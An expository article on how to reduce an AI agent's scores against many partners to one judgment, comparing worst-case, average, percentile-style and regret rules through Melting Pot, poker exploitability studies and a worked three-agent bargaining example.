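# Scoring AI agents across unknown partners: worst case, average, percentile and regret

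## The problem: many partners, one judgment

Multi-agent evaluation tests an AI agent by placing it among other agents or people and measuring how well it does. The agent might bargain over a price, merge into traffic or share a kitchen. Its result depends on both its own behaviour and that of whoever it meets, and the tester seldom knows beforehand who that will be. A bargaining agent that does well with a patient counterpart may concede everything to a ruthless one. So the tester tries several counterparts and must then turn the results into a single judgment about whether to release the agent, hold it back or prefer it to another version.

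The *agent under test* is the fixed agent being considered for release. A *partner* is any other agent or person it interacts with, whether helpful, indifferent or hostile. The *partner pool* is the finite set of partners that the tester uses. Each pairing of agent and partner produces a score, usually a mean over many episodes, and one agent's scores with every partner in the pool form a row of numbers. A rule then reduces the row to one number, such as the lowest score, the mean under stated weights, the mean of the worst tenth, or the largest gap between what the agent scored and what it could have scored.

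### How Melting Pot fills in the row

The standard protocol comes from Melting Pot, a benchmark that DeepMind released in 2021 for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) motivates it with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival fleets or will sell so well that they mostly meet each other, so the cars have to cope with both situations.

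Every test scenario in the benchmark combines a *substrate* with a *background population*. The substrate is the physical part of a game, made up of the map, the objects and the rules of movement. The background population is a set of ready-made agents, or bots, that the tester puts into the substrate.

1. Developers train their agent on the substrate for as long as they like and by almost any method they like. They never get access to the background population.
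2. Training stops, and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions given what it has observed so far) stays frozen. The agent can still respond to what a partner does during an episode, since the policy takes past observations as an input, but nobody retrains it.
3. The tester fills some of the seats in the game with copies of the agent and the rest with bots. The copies may outnumber the bots ("resident" mode) or the bots may outnumber the copies ("visitor" mode).
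4. The score is the mean total reward of the copies. The bots' rewards do not count.

The Melting Pot papers call the agents under test "focal" and the score in step 4 the *focal per-capita return*. With *m* copies in the game it is (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₘ)/*m*, where *R*ᵢ is the expected total reward of copy *i*. (Strictly, a developer may submit a population of several policies, and the tester draws from it to fill the seats. A single agent is the simplest case.)

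In the game *Allelopathic Harvest*, sixteen players plant and eat berries, and a colour ripens faster the more of the field it covers. A player earns 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one visitor-mode scenario, four copies of the tested agent prefer red, and the twelve bots around them all plant green. The copies have to recognise a convention they dislike and go along with it, so the test can reveal a weakness in an agent that trained among red planters and never practised this.

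Evaluators hide the partners because scores earned among familiar partners can be badly misleading. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the group's reward instead of their own. In two coordination games, several of these agents scored about as well as their selfish counterparts during training, when they played only with each other. With unfamiliar partners, their scores fell much closer to those of an agent that acts at random. They had learned only how to cooperate with cooperators, and partners who defected could exploit them.

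Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, extended the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. At that size the raw returns need a common scale, since one game pays out in single digits and another in hundreds. For each scenario the benchmark sets the worst agent's return to 0 and the best agent's to 1, and places everyone else in between:

score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

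Two agents are meant to mark the ends of the scale. The one at the bottom acts at random, and the one at the top is a specialist that trains directly on the test scenario, which ordinary contestants may not do. Sometimes the ranking doesn't hold. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every other agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them.

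Under this formula, one minus the normalised score is the agent's shortfall from the best known result, as a fraction of the range. Averaging normalised scores therefore amounts to averaging these shortfalls, so it already includes part of the idea behind regret, even if nobody has chosen regret as the rule.

The benchmark papers then average the scores over scenarios. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that this was a simple choice among many, and that any ranking of agents depends on how much each scenario contributes to the total. An algorithm called OPRE came second of the three tested in the 2021 release, but last in the 2022 release. Agapiou and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Most are technical changes to the algorithms and the computing setup, but one is that the newly added scenarios were harder for OPRE, in which case the change of partner pool helped to change the ranking.

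Scores are also averaged before this last step. Each scenario score is a mean over episodes and copies, and also over draws of bots when the background population contains several different ones. The lowest scenario score identifies the worst scenario, but the agent may do even worse against a single bot in it, because the score averages results with that bot and with easier ones.

The score also leaves out how the partners fare. Both Melting Pot papers recommend extra measurements for agents that will be used in practice, such as the mean return of the background players, which can reveal an agent that prospers at everyone else's expense. A tester who cares about this can include it in the score, but still has to reduce the row to one number.

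Researchers still use the protocol. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses a Melting Pot contest that scored entries by the same per-capita return, scaled so that a score above 1 beats the best baseline agent and a score below 0 is worse than the worst baseline agent. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) keeps the hidden partners and the frozen policy but reports the mean score over the test scenarios, the lowest score in any scenario, and the largest regret in any scenario. *Regret* here means the best score any policy could achieve in a scenario minus the agent's score. These three measures can rank different agents first, and all of them are much older than the benchmark.

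### Where the rules come from

In 1939 the statistician Abraham Wald began to recast statistical problems as decisions under uncertainty. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) lists the four parts of Wald's model: a set of available actions; a set of possible states of the world, of which one is true but unknown; a loss for each combination of action and state; and an experiment that gives some information about the true state. In agent scoring, the action is to release agent A, B or C, the unknown state is the partner the agent will meet, and a low score is the loss. A partner who reacts to the agent still counts as one state, because the state is the partner's whole policy, not a single move. The experiment fits less well. Wald's experiment gives information about which state is true, but a test episode with a hostile bot shows only how the agent fares against that bot, not how often such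 bots will turn up.

For the case without probabilities, Wald proposed *minimax*, which chooses the action whose largest expected loss is smallest. With scores instead of losses, this becomes *maximin*, which chooses the agent with the highest worst-case score. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) thought the rule reasonable when no prior distribution over the states exists or the experimenter does not know it. Where a prior is known, he allowed that the best action may be the one with the lowest average loss, which he called a Bayes solution. In 1951, Leonard Savage applied the minimax rule to regret instead of raw loss. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he developed subjective expected utility, in which a decision-maker puts their own probabilities on the states and maximises the resulting average utility. The mathematician John Milnor compared the rival rules by their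 axioms in *Games Against Nature* (1951), which treats the unknown state as the move of an opponent called nature.

### Three agents and four partners

A small table of made-up numbers shows how the rules work. Three candidate agents each bargain with four partners. The cooperative partner looks for deals that suit both sides, the hard bargainer concedes little, the erratic partner is unpredictable, and the exploiter takes advantage of any trust the agent shows. Scores range from 0 to 100.

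| | Cooperative | Hard bargainer | Erratic | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Agent B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent C | 75 | 60 | 50 | 25 |

Agent A trusts its partners, and it does better than the other agents with three of them but loses everything to the fourth. Agent B plays so safely that it scores the same with every partner. Agent C gives up some of A's gains for partial protection against the fourth partner.

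The tester needs a rule because none of the three agents can be thrown out as plainly worse. All three are what Wald calls *admissible*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well with every partner and better with at least one. A beats C with the first three partners, but C beats A with the exploiter. B beats both of the others with the exploiter and loses to both with every other partner.

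The first way to score the agents is by their average, with equal weight on each partner. Agent A gets (90 + 70 + 60 + 0)/4 = 55, Agent B gets 40, and Agent C gets (75 + 60 + 50 + 25)/4 = 52.5, so Agent A ranks narrowly ahead of Agent C.

The worst-case score is the lowest number in each row: 0 for A, 40 for B and 25 for C. Agent B wins.

Calculating regret also requires the best achievable score with each partner. If no possible agent could beat the best entry in each column, those scores are 90, 70, 60 and 40. An agent's regret with each partner is the best achievable score minus the agent's own score.

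| Regret | Cooperative | Hard bargainer | Erratic | Exploiter | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Agent C | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Minimax regret picks the agent whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. Its score is never more than 15 points below what was possible. Agent B, which wins on the worst case, comes last here because it falls 50 points short with the cooperative partner.

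| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 55 | 40 | 52.5 | A |
| Worst case | 0 | 40 | 25 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 40 | 50 | 15 | C |

The same twelve scores yield three different winners, depending on the scoring rule. The average ranks the agents A, C, B, and the worst case reverses that order.

### Ranking candidates and passing one

So far, the tester has had to choose one of three agents. Often there is only one agent, and the tester must decide whether it is good enough to release. The tester then needs a *floor*, a minimum score that the agent must reach whatever its rivals score.

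Wald's book contains an early industrial version of the pass-or-fail problem. An inspector receives a batch of manufactured goods with an unknown proportion *p* of defective units, and wants to accept the batch if *p* is below some threshold *p*₀ and reject it otherwise. The inspector judges each batch separately, so may accept every batch that week or none.

A ranking puts an agent first even if every agent is bad. If the tester requires a score of at least 45 with every partner, all three agents fail, although the maximin rule still ranks B first. A minimum average of 50 passes A and C but fails B, while a minimum worst-case score of 20 passes B and C but fails A. So a tester making a pass-or-fail decision has to choose a threshold as well as a rule.

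A floor only makes sense if the scores mean something on their own. A scale that runs from the worst to the best agent tried can rank agents and still be useless for setting a floor. Agapiou and colleagues ran into this with *Coins*, a game in which the random agent's return was so far below the others' that all the trained agents got high normalised scores, even though none had learned to cooperate. A floor of, say, 0.8 on that scale could have passed agents that lacked the skill the tester wanted. Regret has a similar limitation, since an agent can have no regret with a partner and still score zero if zero was the best any agent could get.

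Villin and colleagues consider the worst-case score the better target when an agent must never fall below some level of performance. They give the example of casualties in surgery.

A tester can also combine the two kinds of decision. Wald noted that some errors may cost lives and others only money, so a statistician may want to limit the probability of the deadly errors before optimising the rest. In the running example, a tester might require at least 20 points with every partner and choose the agent with the highest average among those that pass. This rules out A and selects C, whose average of 52.5 is higher than B's 40. If the requirement is 30 points, C also fails, leaving only B.

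## Scoring by the worst partner

If *U*(π, σ) is the mean score of agent π with partner σ, the agent's worst-case score is

*U*ₘᵢₙ(π) = the minimum of *U*(π, σ) over all partners σ in the pool.

The maximin rule selects the agent with the highest minimum score, which in the running table is Agent B with 40. The rule uses each agent's average score with each partner, not its scores in single episodes, so B's 40 with the exploiter could mean 40 in every episode, or 80 in half of them and 0 in the rest.

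### Worst partner and worst weighting

The rule looks like the opposite of averaging, but it is also an average with hostile weights. Give each partner σ a weight β(σ), with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1. The agent's average score under these weights is

*U*(π, β) = Σ β(σ) *U*(π, σ).

Suppose an adversary who knows the agent's scores sets the weights to make this average as low as possible. The average can't fall below the agent's lowest score, because an average is never smaller than the smallest number in it. The adversary can reach that score by putting all the weight on the worst partner. So the lowest possible weighted average equals the agent's score with its worst partner. Agent C, for example, averages 52.5 under equal weights, about 43 if the exploiter gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, and 25 if the exploiter gets all of it.

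Villin and colleagues take this result from earlier work on uncertain environments and apply it to partners. It means Agent B will average at least 40 with any mix of these four partners. But the worst mix depends on the agent. Two agents may have different worst partners, so the maximin rule may compare one agent's score with a hard bargainer to another's score with an exploiter.

If the designer can also choose the agent freely, it might matter whether the designer or the adversary commits first. When the adversary sees the agent before setting the weights, the designer can guarantee at most the highest worst-case score, max over π of min over β. When the designer sees the weights first, the result is min over β of max over π, which can't be lower because the designer knows more. The game *has a value* if the two numbers are equal.

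Suppose an agent and a partner meet in a corridor, and each steps to its own left or right at the same time. They score 1 if both go left or both go right, and 0 if they collide. The pool contains one partner who always goes left and one who always goes right. An agent that always goes left has a worst-case score of 0, but one that tosses a fair coin averages ½ with each partner. Every agent's average score across the two partners is exactly ½, so no agent can guarantee more than that, and the value of the game is ½.

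Villin and colleagues argue that there is always a value when the pool, the game's states and actions, and the number of rounds are all finite:

1. Under these conditions there are finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that never randomise.
2. A policy that does randomise is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy *d* before play starts, with some probability φ(*d*).
3. Its average score is then the sum of φ(*d*) β(σ) *U*(*d*, σ) over all *d* and σ. This is linear in φ when β is fixed, and linear in β when φ is fixed.
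4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that for such a function the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference.

When the game has a value, the maximin agent is also optimal for the worst weighting of partners. But an agent that is optimal for that weighting may not be maximin. For example, always going left is as good as anything else under equal weights, yet it scores 0 with the partner who goes right. So a designer can't just find the worst weighting, train the best agent for it and expect that agent to be robust.

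Step 3 fails when several copies of the agent play at once, as they can in Melting Pot. For example, suppose two copies and one partner are in the corridor, and everyone scores 1 only if all three choose the same direction. If each copy independently goes left with probability *p*, the copies score *p*² with the left-going partner and (1 − *p*)² with the other. The highest score they can guarantee is ¼, at *p* = ½. But a designer who knows the weights can always get at least ½ by making both copies follow whichever partner has more weight. The two orders therefore give ¼ and ½, so there is no value unless the copies can share a single coin toss. This doesn't affect the worst-case score of a finished agent, which only requires the score to be linear in the weights.

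### Exploitability

In a two-player *zero-sum* game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is the other side's loss. The worst partner is therefore an opponent who plays the best response to the agent, as any selfish opponent with enough skill would want to do.

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, measures an agent by its score against a best-responding opponent. The *game value* is the score that optimal play guarantees, and the agent's shortfall is the game value minus its actual score. *Exploitability* is the mean shortfall over the two seats. An agent with zero exploitability can't lose on average to anyone if it plays both seats equally often.

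In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the game value is 0. An agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses ¼ per round on average to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is ¼. An agent that plays all three moves equally often has zero exploitability.

Schmid points out that exploitability doesn't distinguish a strong chess program with one obscure weakness from a program that always resigns, because both lose to their worst opponent. Training also doesn't necessarily make an agent less exploitable. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for 100,000 episodes on Leduc poker, a very small poker variant. Its shortfall, summed over the two seats, was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of an agent that acted at random.

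### When the worst partner hurts itself

When the players' interests partly coincide, the minimum is still a lower bound on the agent's score, but a partner may have no reason to push the score that low. For example, a bargaining partner who refuses every offer leaves the agent with nothing but also gets no deal.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage*. In one of their examples, two players share a payoff, and one has an action that gives both −1 whatever the other does. If the designer trains that player to minimise its partner's payoff, it picks this action every time, and the partner can learn nothing. Lauffer and colleagues therefore admit only *rational* partners, meaning those whose behaviour is a best response to at least one way the other player might act. This excludes the sabotaging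 action, and the other player can then guarantee ½ by mixing evenly between two of its actions. In zero-sum games the restriction leaves the worst case unchanged, because the worst opponent already plays a best response to the agent.

They also tested seven trained agents in a grid game where two players, who can't see each other, earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour. The unrestricted adversary learned to collect no coins, and all seven agents scored 0. Against adversaries trained to be rational, the agents' scores ranged from 0 to 0.96, so worst-case scoring could again distinguish between them.

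An agent can score very badly even with a rational partner. In the cooking game Overcooked, one agent scored 240 with a copy of itself, but Lauffer and colleagues found a rational partner with which it scored only 4.6. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around each other, and this partner went counterclockwise.

The restriction judges rationality by the rewards inside the game, so it can exclude harmful partners that an agent might meet in practice. A rival firm might gain from wrecking a negotiation, and some partners malfunction. Leaving these partners out makes the worst-case score too optimistic, but including every conceivable saboteur may give all agents the same score. The tester therefore has to decide which partners are credible enough to include, which requires some of the judgment about likelihood that the worst-case rule seemed to avoid.

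The worst case becomes even harsher with more players, because taking the minimum over everything the others might do amounts to assuming they act as one coordinated opponent. A self-driving car, for example, would be scored as if all the other drivers were conspiring against it.

### Arguments for the rule, and what it costs

The main attraction of the maximin rule is that it needs no weights. A tester who has no idea how often exploiters turn up can still calculate the worst-case score, and the resulting guarantee holds for any mix of partners from the pool. The rule also asks less of the scoring scale than an average does. To find the lowest number in each row and compare these numbers, a tester only has to know which scores are better than others, not by how much. (The scale has already mattered by this point, though, because each entry is itself a mean over episodes.)

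The rule also suits irreversible harm, where good results with other partners can't make up for one disaster. But a high worst-case score does not rule out a disaster, because each partner's score is a mean over episodes. An agent that scores 90 in 99 of 100 episodes with a partner and 0 in the other, where it causes a disaster, still averages 89.1 with that partner. A tester concerned about such harm should measure it directly, for example as the share of episodes without it, and then take the lowest share across partners.

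However, the rule uses only each agent's lowest score. Suppose a fourth agent scored 95 with each of the first three partners and 39 with the exploiter. The maximin rule would still select Agent B, giving up 55 points with three partners to gain one point with the fourth.

Whether worst-case scoring is reasonable depends on how the agent comes to meet its worst partner. Schmid gives the example of a chess player choosing between a move that wins a pawn whatever the reply and one that wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. Against a strong opponent the safe move makes sense, because the opponent is looking for that one reply. If the replies came from someone who wasn't trying to win, the player would want to know how likely the bad one was. Bargaining agents can be in either position. Most partners have no interest in finding Agent A's weakness, but once it becomes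 known that Agent A trusts everyone, exploiters may seek it out. The worst-case score would then predict the agent's results better than the frequency of exploiters before release would suggest.

### Partners with whom nobody can do well

A *degenerate partner* is one with whom every agent gets the same score whatever it does. If we add a stonewaller (a partner who rejects every offer) to the running table, every agent scores 0 with that partner. All three worst-case scores then become 0, and the maximin rule can no longer choose between the agents, even though the agents haven't changed.

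The damage depends on how low the common score is. If every agent scores 30 with a degenerate partner, the worst-case scores are 0, 30 and 25, and Agent B still ranks first. If every agent scores 20 with that partner, Agents B and C tie.

Degenerate partners also cause trouble in training. If an adversary sets the weights, it can put all the weight on a degenerate partner, and the agent then gets no information about how to improve. Villin and colleagues rule this out by assuming a *non-degenerative* pool, in which at least two policies score differently with each partner. They consider this realistic for most cooperative tasks, as long as the partners behave reasonably or can't completely cancel out the agent's actions.

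That seems plausible in a kitchen where one cook can finish a dish alone, only more slowly. It is much less plausible in bargaining, where either side can veto any deal, unless the score also rewards an agent for walking away early. The condition is also weak, because it requires only that some two policies score differently, and these need not be among the candidates. If a partner gives A, B and C a score of 0 but would give 80 to some agent nobody has built, the pool is non-degenerative and the candidates still tie. The condition also allows very small differences. A partner who gives the three agents 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would determine the ranking, even though those differences may be noise.

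A tester can look for columns in which every agent scores the same, but if a column is all zeros, it may be that no agent could do better with this partner, or that none of the agents tried so far is good enough. If the second explanation is true and the tester drops the partner, the test loses its most useful result. Scoring by regret handles truly degenerate partners automatically, because every agent already gets the best achievable score with them and so has zero regret.

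### The minimum falls as the search continues

A worst-case score from a finite pool is an upper bound on the worst case over all possible partners, because adding a partner can lower the minimum but never raise it. Villin and colleagues prove a limit on how far the score can fall with untested partners who behave much like tested ones, but a partner unlike those tested can lower it a great deal.

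The Go program KataGo plays at a superhuman level, so it would have had a high worst-case score against a pool of strong human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games. The opponents won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well in general. Human experts could learn to do the same without a computer's help. Even versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

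Computing an exact worst case is usually impractical because it requires searching the whole game tree. That search is barely feasible for the simplest common form of two-player Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. Timbers and colleagues instead approximate the worst case by holding the agent fixed and training an opponent to exploit it as much as possible. Because the agent is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary learning problem.

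They tested the method on three crude poker players whose weaknesses they could calculate exactly. They compared it with *local best response*, an older method that looks only a few moves ahead and relies on a hand-written poker rule. The figures are losses in big blinds (a standard forced bet) per game, summed over both seats.

| Agent | True worst-case loss | Found by trained opponent | Found by local best response |
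|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The trained opponent missed almost a third of the weakness in the agent that always calls, while local best response missed over a third of the weakness in the random agent. So the measured minimum depends on the tester's search method as well as on how long the search runs.

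This makes it unsafe to compare agents that had different amounts of testing. Suppose one team searches hard for partners who lower Agent B's score and finds one who holds it to 20, while nobody tests Agent C further and its score stays at 25. Agent C now ranks first because Agent B was tested more thoroughly. One solution is to test every agent with the same fixed panel. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for the strategy game StarCraft II, does this by basing a measure of robustness on an agent's lowest win rate against a set of reference agents. The results are comparable, but the lowest win rate on the panel is weak evidence of how an agent would do against opponents outside it. If testers search for new partners instead, they should give each agent the same search methods and budget. Even then, as the poker figures show, a method may be better at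 finding one agent's weaknesses than another's.

Timbers and colleagues suggest using the difficulty of the search as a measure, for example how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the agent. This would distinguish the strong chess program from the one that always resigns.

Random error has the opposite effect and lowers the measured minimum. With only a few episodes per partner, the agent's scores with some partners will be too low by chance, and the minimum is likely to be one of those scores. Testing many partners for a few episodes each can therefore make an agent look fragile when it has no particular weakness. It helps to rerun the apparent worst partner on fresh episodes and report the new score.

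### Staying safe while learning to win

Agent B is safe with an exploiter, but it does no better with a generous partner. In repeated games, an agent can sometimes avoid this trade-off. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, ICML 2025) studies two players who play the same symmetric zero-sum game for *T* rounds. The game's value is 0 because the players' positions are interchangeable. A player who uses the maximin strategy in every round loses nothing on average but may win nothing from a weak opponent. A standard learning algorithm can win an amount proportional to *T* from a weak opponent, but it may lose an amount proportional to √*T* to a strong one while it learns.

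The algorithm plays a mixture of the safe strategy and a learning algorithm, starting with a tiny share α for the learner. Whenever the results so far suggest that the safe strategy is doing much worse than some alternative, the algorithm doubles α and restarts the learner. In each round, the player sees only the result of its own action, not what other actions would have earned.

If each round's loss lies between 0 and 1, the player's total expected loss exceeds that of the safe strategy by at most 1, however many rounds there are. This follows from the doubling. In successive phases the mixture can fall behind the safe strategy by at most 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the algorithm leaves a phase only when it is estimated to have gained at least that amount. By the third phase it has gained at least 1 + 2 = 3 and can lose at most 4, so its net loss is at most 1. Its shortfall against the best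 fixed strategy in hindsight grows roughly as √*T*/δ, where δ is the lowest probability that the safe strategy gives to any action.

Müller and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm over 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. One opponent played the maximin strategy except that it always bet when it held a jack, the lowest card. The maximin strategy won nothing from this mistake. The new algorithm at first earned about as much as the maximin strategy, then exploited the opponent at close to the best possible rate, without the early losses of an ordinary learner.

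The guarantee holds only in expectation, so a single run can lose more. It also requires the safe strategy to use every action at least occasionally, because a player that never tries an action can't find out that it is better. If the safe strategy leaves some actions out, as it does in Kuhn poker, the algorithm can ignore them too, but it then gives up any winnings that depend on them. Progress can also be slow. In rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 rounds, the settings used in the proof give the learner a share of less than 1% at the start, and against an opponent who always plays rock, that share would first double only after about 560 rounds.

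The bound on losses holds against any opponent, but the winnings are guaranteed only against an opponent whose play does not depend on what the agent does. An adaptive opponent could play badly at first, then switch to its own maximin strategy as soon as the agent began to exploit it. Müller and colleagues leave open how much an agent could still gain against such an opponent.

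## Scoring by the average over a partner distribution

Unlike the maximin rule, an average can account for how often an agent will meet each partner. The agent's *average score* is again *U*(π, β) = Σ β(σ) *U*(π, σ), but now the tester, rather than an adversary, sets the weights β(σ). The tester fixes these weights, called the *partner distribution*, in advance and uses them for every agent.

Some researchers have long considered the average the most important measure. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) held that the best algorithm for learning to play games is the one with the highest average reward. They regarded other researchers' theoretical guarantees as proxies for average reward.

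### The weights in M3-Bench

A current example comes from Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, who tested 11 language models and 50 people on 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflict. The games range from the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. Each model plays 50 episodes against every type of opponent in a fixed pool, which includes rule-based players and language models. The score of agent *a* on game τ is

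*S*(*a*, τ) = Σ β(τ, *o*) × (mean score of *a* over its episodes of τ against opponent type *o*).

The formula allows any weights, which may differ from game to game. The default weights are uniform, so with ten opponent types each would count for a tenth. The overall score is then the unweighted mean over the 24 games.

Uniform weights are still an assumption about partners, and that assumption depends on how the designers sort partners into types. If the tester in the running example split the exploiter into two types that behave alike, exploiters would make up two fifths of the pool instead of a quarter, and Agent C would overtake Agent A with an average of 47 to 44.

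### The argument from expected utility

The main argument for the average comes from expected utility theory. Applied to partners, it needs three premises:

1. The scores measure value, so a rise from 0 to 40 is worth as much as a rise from 40 to 80.
2. The weights express how often the agent will meet each partner, or how strongly the tester believes that it will.
3. A gain with one partner can make up for a loss with another.

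If all three hold, the average score is the value the tester should expect from releasing the agent, so choosing an agent with a lower average means giving up some expected value.

Agent A is a good test of average scoring because it gains from most partners but gets nothing from exploiters. Suppose exploiters are 2% of partners and the other three types are equally common. Agent A then averages 71.9, Agent C 60.9 and Agent B 40, so A ranks first by a wide margin despite failing with exploiters.

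Whether that is a mistake depends first on what the zero stands for. The recommendation looks sensible if zero means that no deal took place. But if the agent signed away its user's house, the true value may be far below zero, which a scale that stops at zero can't show. Agent C would overtake A if A's result with an exploiter were worth less than about −550 in the same units. An average can therefore account for rare disasters only if the scores reflect how bad they are. M3-Bench converts its measurements to a scale from 0 to 1 and cuts off anything outside fixed bounds, which is harmless only if nothing important falls outside them.

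Value may also rise more slowly than the score. If the value of a result were the square root of its score, Agent C would beat Agent A under equal weights, by 7.1 to 6.4, because A's extra points with easy partners would count for less. (A tester who believes this should convert each episode's score before averaging, since the entries in the table are already means.)

A score may even measure the wrong thing. M3-Bench tells each model to maximise its own total payoff, but the behavioural part of its score in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the mean of four indicators: how often the model cooperates, how often both players cooperate, how rarely the model exploits a cooperator, and how efficient its payoff is. Against an opponent who always defects, a model earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Yet the cooperator gets full marks on two indicators and the defector on two at most, so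 the model that lets itself be exploited scores at least as well. When the models can talk, the behavioural part is only a third of the total, and the rest comes from a judge model's marks for stated reasoning and for messages. Xie and colleagues say they want to profile each agent, not to show that higher scores are always better. The indicators are reasonable for that purpose, but a firm choosing a bargaining agent for its customers would have to score what the customers get.

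A 2% weight on exploiters can mean two different things. If it means that one deal in fifty is with an exploiter, an agent that makes thousands of deals will almost certainly end up close to its average. The tester may instead believe there is a 2% chance that the whole market consists of exploiters. Agent A then has a 98% chance of averaging 73.3 and a 2% chance of earning nothing. The average is 71.9 in both cases, and they are equally good under expected utility theory if the scores measure value. A firm that could not survive earning nothing would not consider them equally good, which suggests that its scores leave out the harm of going under.

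The weights also have to match the partners the agent meets after release. If Agent A attracts exploiters, the 2% weight they were given before release is too low.

The premise that gains offset losses is easiest to accept when the same party receives both. A firm that runs Agent A in a thousand deals and keeps all the proceeds can set the twenty or so failures against the rest. If a thousand customers make one deal each, those who meet an exploiter get nothing, and the 90 points that others got don't help them. The average still favours the agent with the larger total, however unevenly that total is divided among the customers. Compensation can sometimes repair this, though not if the failure kills someone. The firm could pay 25 points, which is what Agent C would have earned, to every customer who meets an exploiter. Taking about half a point from each of the other customers would cover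 this and leave them with an average of 72.8, against 61.7 under Agent C.

Offsetting also does not work when a failure stops the agent from earning anything later. If 2% of partners are exploiters, the chance of making 100 deals without meeting one is 13%. If the first such meeting bankrupts the firm, adding up the value of 100 deals makes no sense, because most will never happen.

A defender of expected utility can answer most of these objections by including bankruptcy or unfairness between customers in the scores, or by scoring whole sequences of deals instead of single ones. But the tester then needs scores that benchmarks rarely supply. The average is most convincing when stakes are moderate, there are many deals, and one party bears all the results.

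### Average regret gives the same ranking

Some testers would rather judge an agent by its regret, since a low score with a difficult partner may be the best that anyone could do. Under an average this makes no difference to the ranking. If *V*(σ) is the best achievable score with partner σ, the agent's average regret is

Σ β(σ) [*V*(σ) − *U*(π, σ)] = Σ β(σ) *V*(σ) − *U*(π, β).

The first term on the right contains no π, so it is the same for every agent. Average regret is therefore a constant minus the average score, so an agent with a higher average score has a lower average regret by the same margin. In the running table, the best achievable scores average 65 under equal weights. A, B and C have average scores of 55, 40 and 52.5, so their average regrets are 10, 25 and 12.5.

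*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to design a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates. It considers teams that share a reward, but the algebra doesn't depend on that. Because the agent's future teammates and their frequencies are unknown, the method trains against the largest regret instead of the average, and the choice between score and regret then matters. The worst-case rule scores an agent by its smallest *U*(π, σ), while minimax regret scores it by its largest *V*(σ) − *U*(π, σ). Since *V*(σ) varies between partners, these may occur with different partners, and *V*(σ) can't be separated out as a constant. The worst-case rule can therefore favor Agent B and minimax regret Agent C from the same table.

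The equivalence requires the same weights and the same estimate of *V*(σ) for every agent. Suppose the weights differed because releasing Agent A would attract exploiters until they made up 30% of its partners, while they would make up only 25% of Agent C's. Agent A would average 51.3 with an average regret of 12, and Agent C would average 52.5 with an average regret of 12.5. Agent C would have the higher score but Agent A the lower regret, because A would face a harder mix of partners.

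The result saves a lot of work for a tester who only wants a ranking, because the average doesn't require finding the best response to each partner, which can take a separate training run. It also means that a degenerate partner can't change the ranking. If the stonewaller joins the pool and all five partners count equally, the averages fall to 44 for A, 32 for B and 42 for C, but the order stays the same. Adding the stonewaller can still change which agents meet a minimum average. With a minimum of 50, A and C passed before and now both fail.

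### Break-even shares

The usual objection to the average is that nobody knows the partner distribution. But a tester often needs to know much less than the whole distribution. Let *p* be the share of exploiters in the running example, and let the other three partners split the rest equally. Agent A averages 73.3 with those three and Agent C averages 61.7, so the average scores are

- Agent A: 73.3(1 − *p*)
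- Agent B: 40
- Agent C: 61.7(1 − *p*) + 25*p*

Agent A scores 11.7 points more than C with an ordinary partner and 25 fewer with an exploiter. Their averages tie when 11.7(1 − *p*) = 25*p*, where *p* is the share of exploiters. This gives *p* = 11.7/(11.7 + 25), or about 32%. Agent C scores 21.7 points more than B with an ordinary partner and 15 fewer with an exploiter, so their averages tie when exploiters make up about 59% of partners.

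| Share of exploiters | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3 | 40 | 61.7 | A |
| 10% | 66.0 | 40 | 58.0 | A |
| 25% | 55.0 | 40 | 52.5 | A |
| 32% | 50.0 | 40 | 50.0 | A and C |
| 50% | 36.7 | 40 | 43.3 | C |
| 59% | 30.0 | 40 | 40.0 | B and C |
| 75% | 18.3 | 40 | 34.2 | B |

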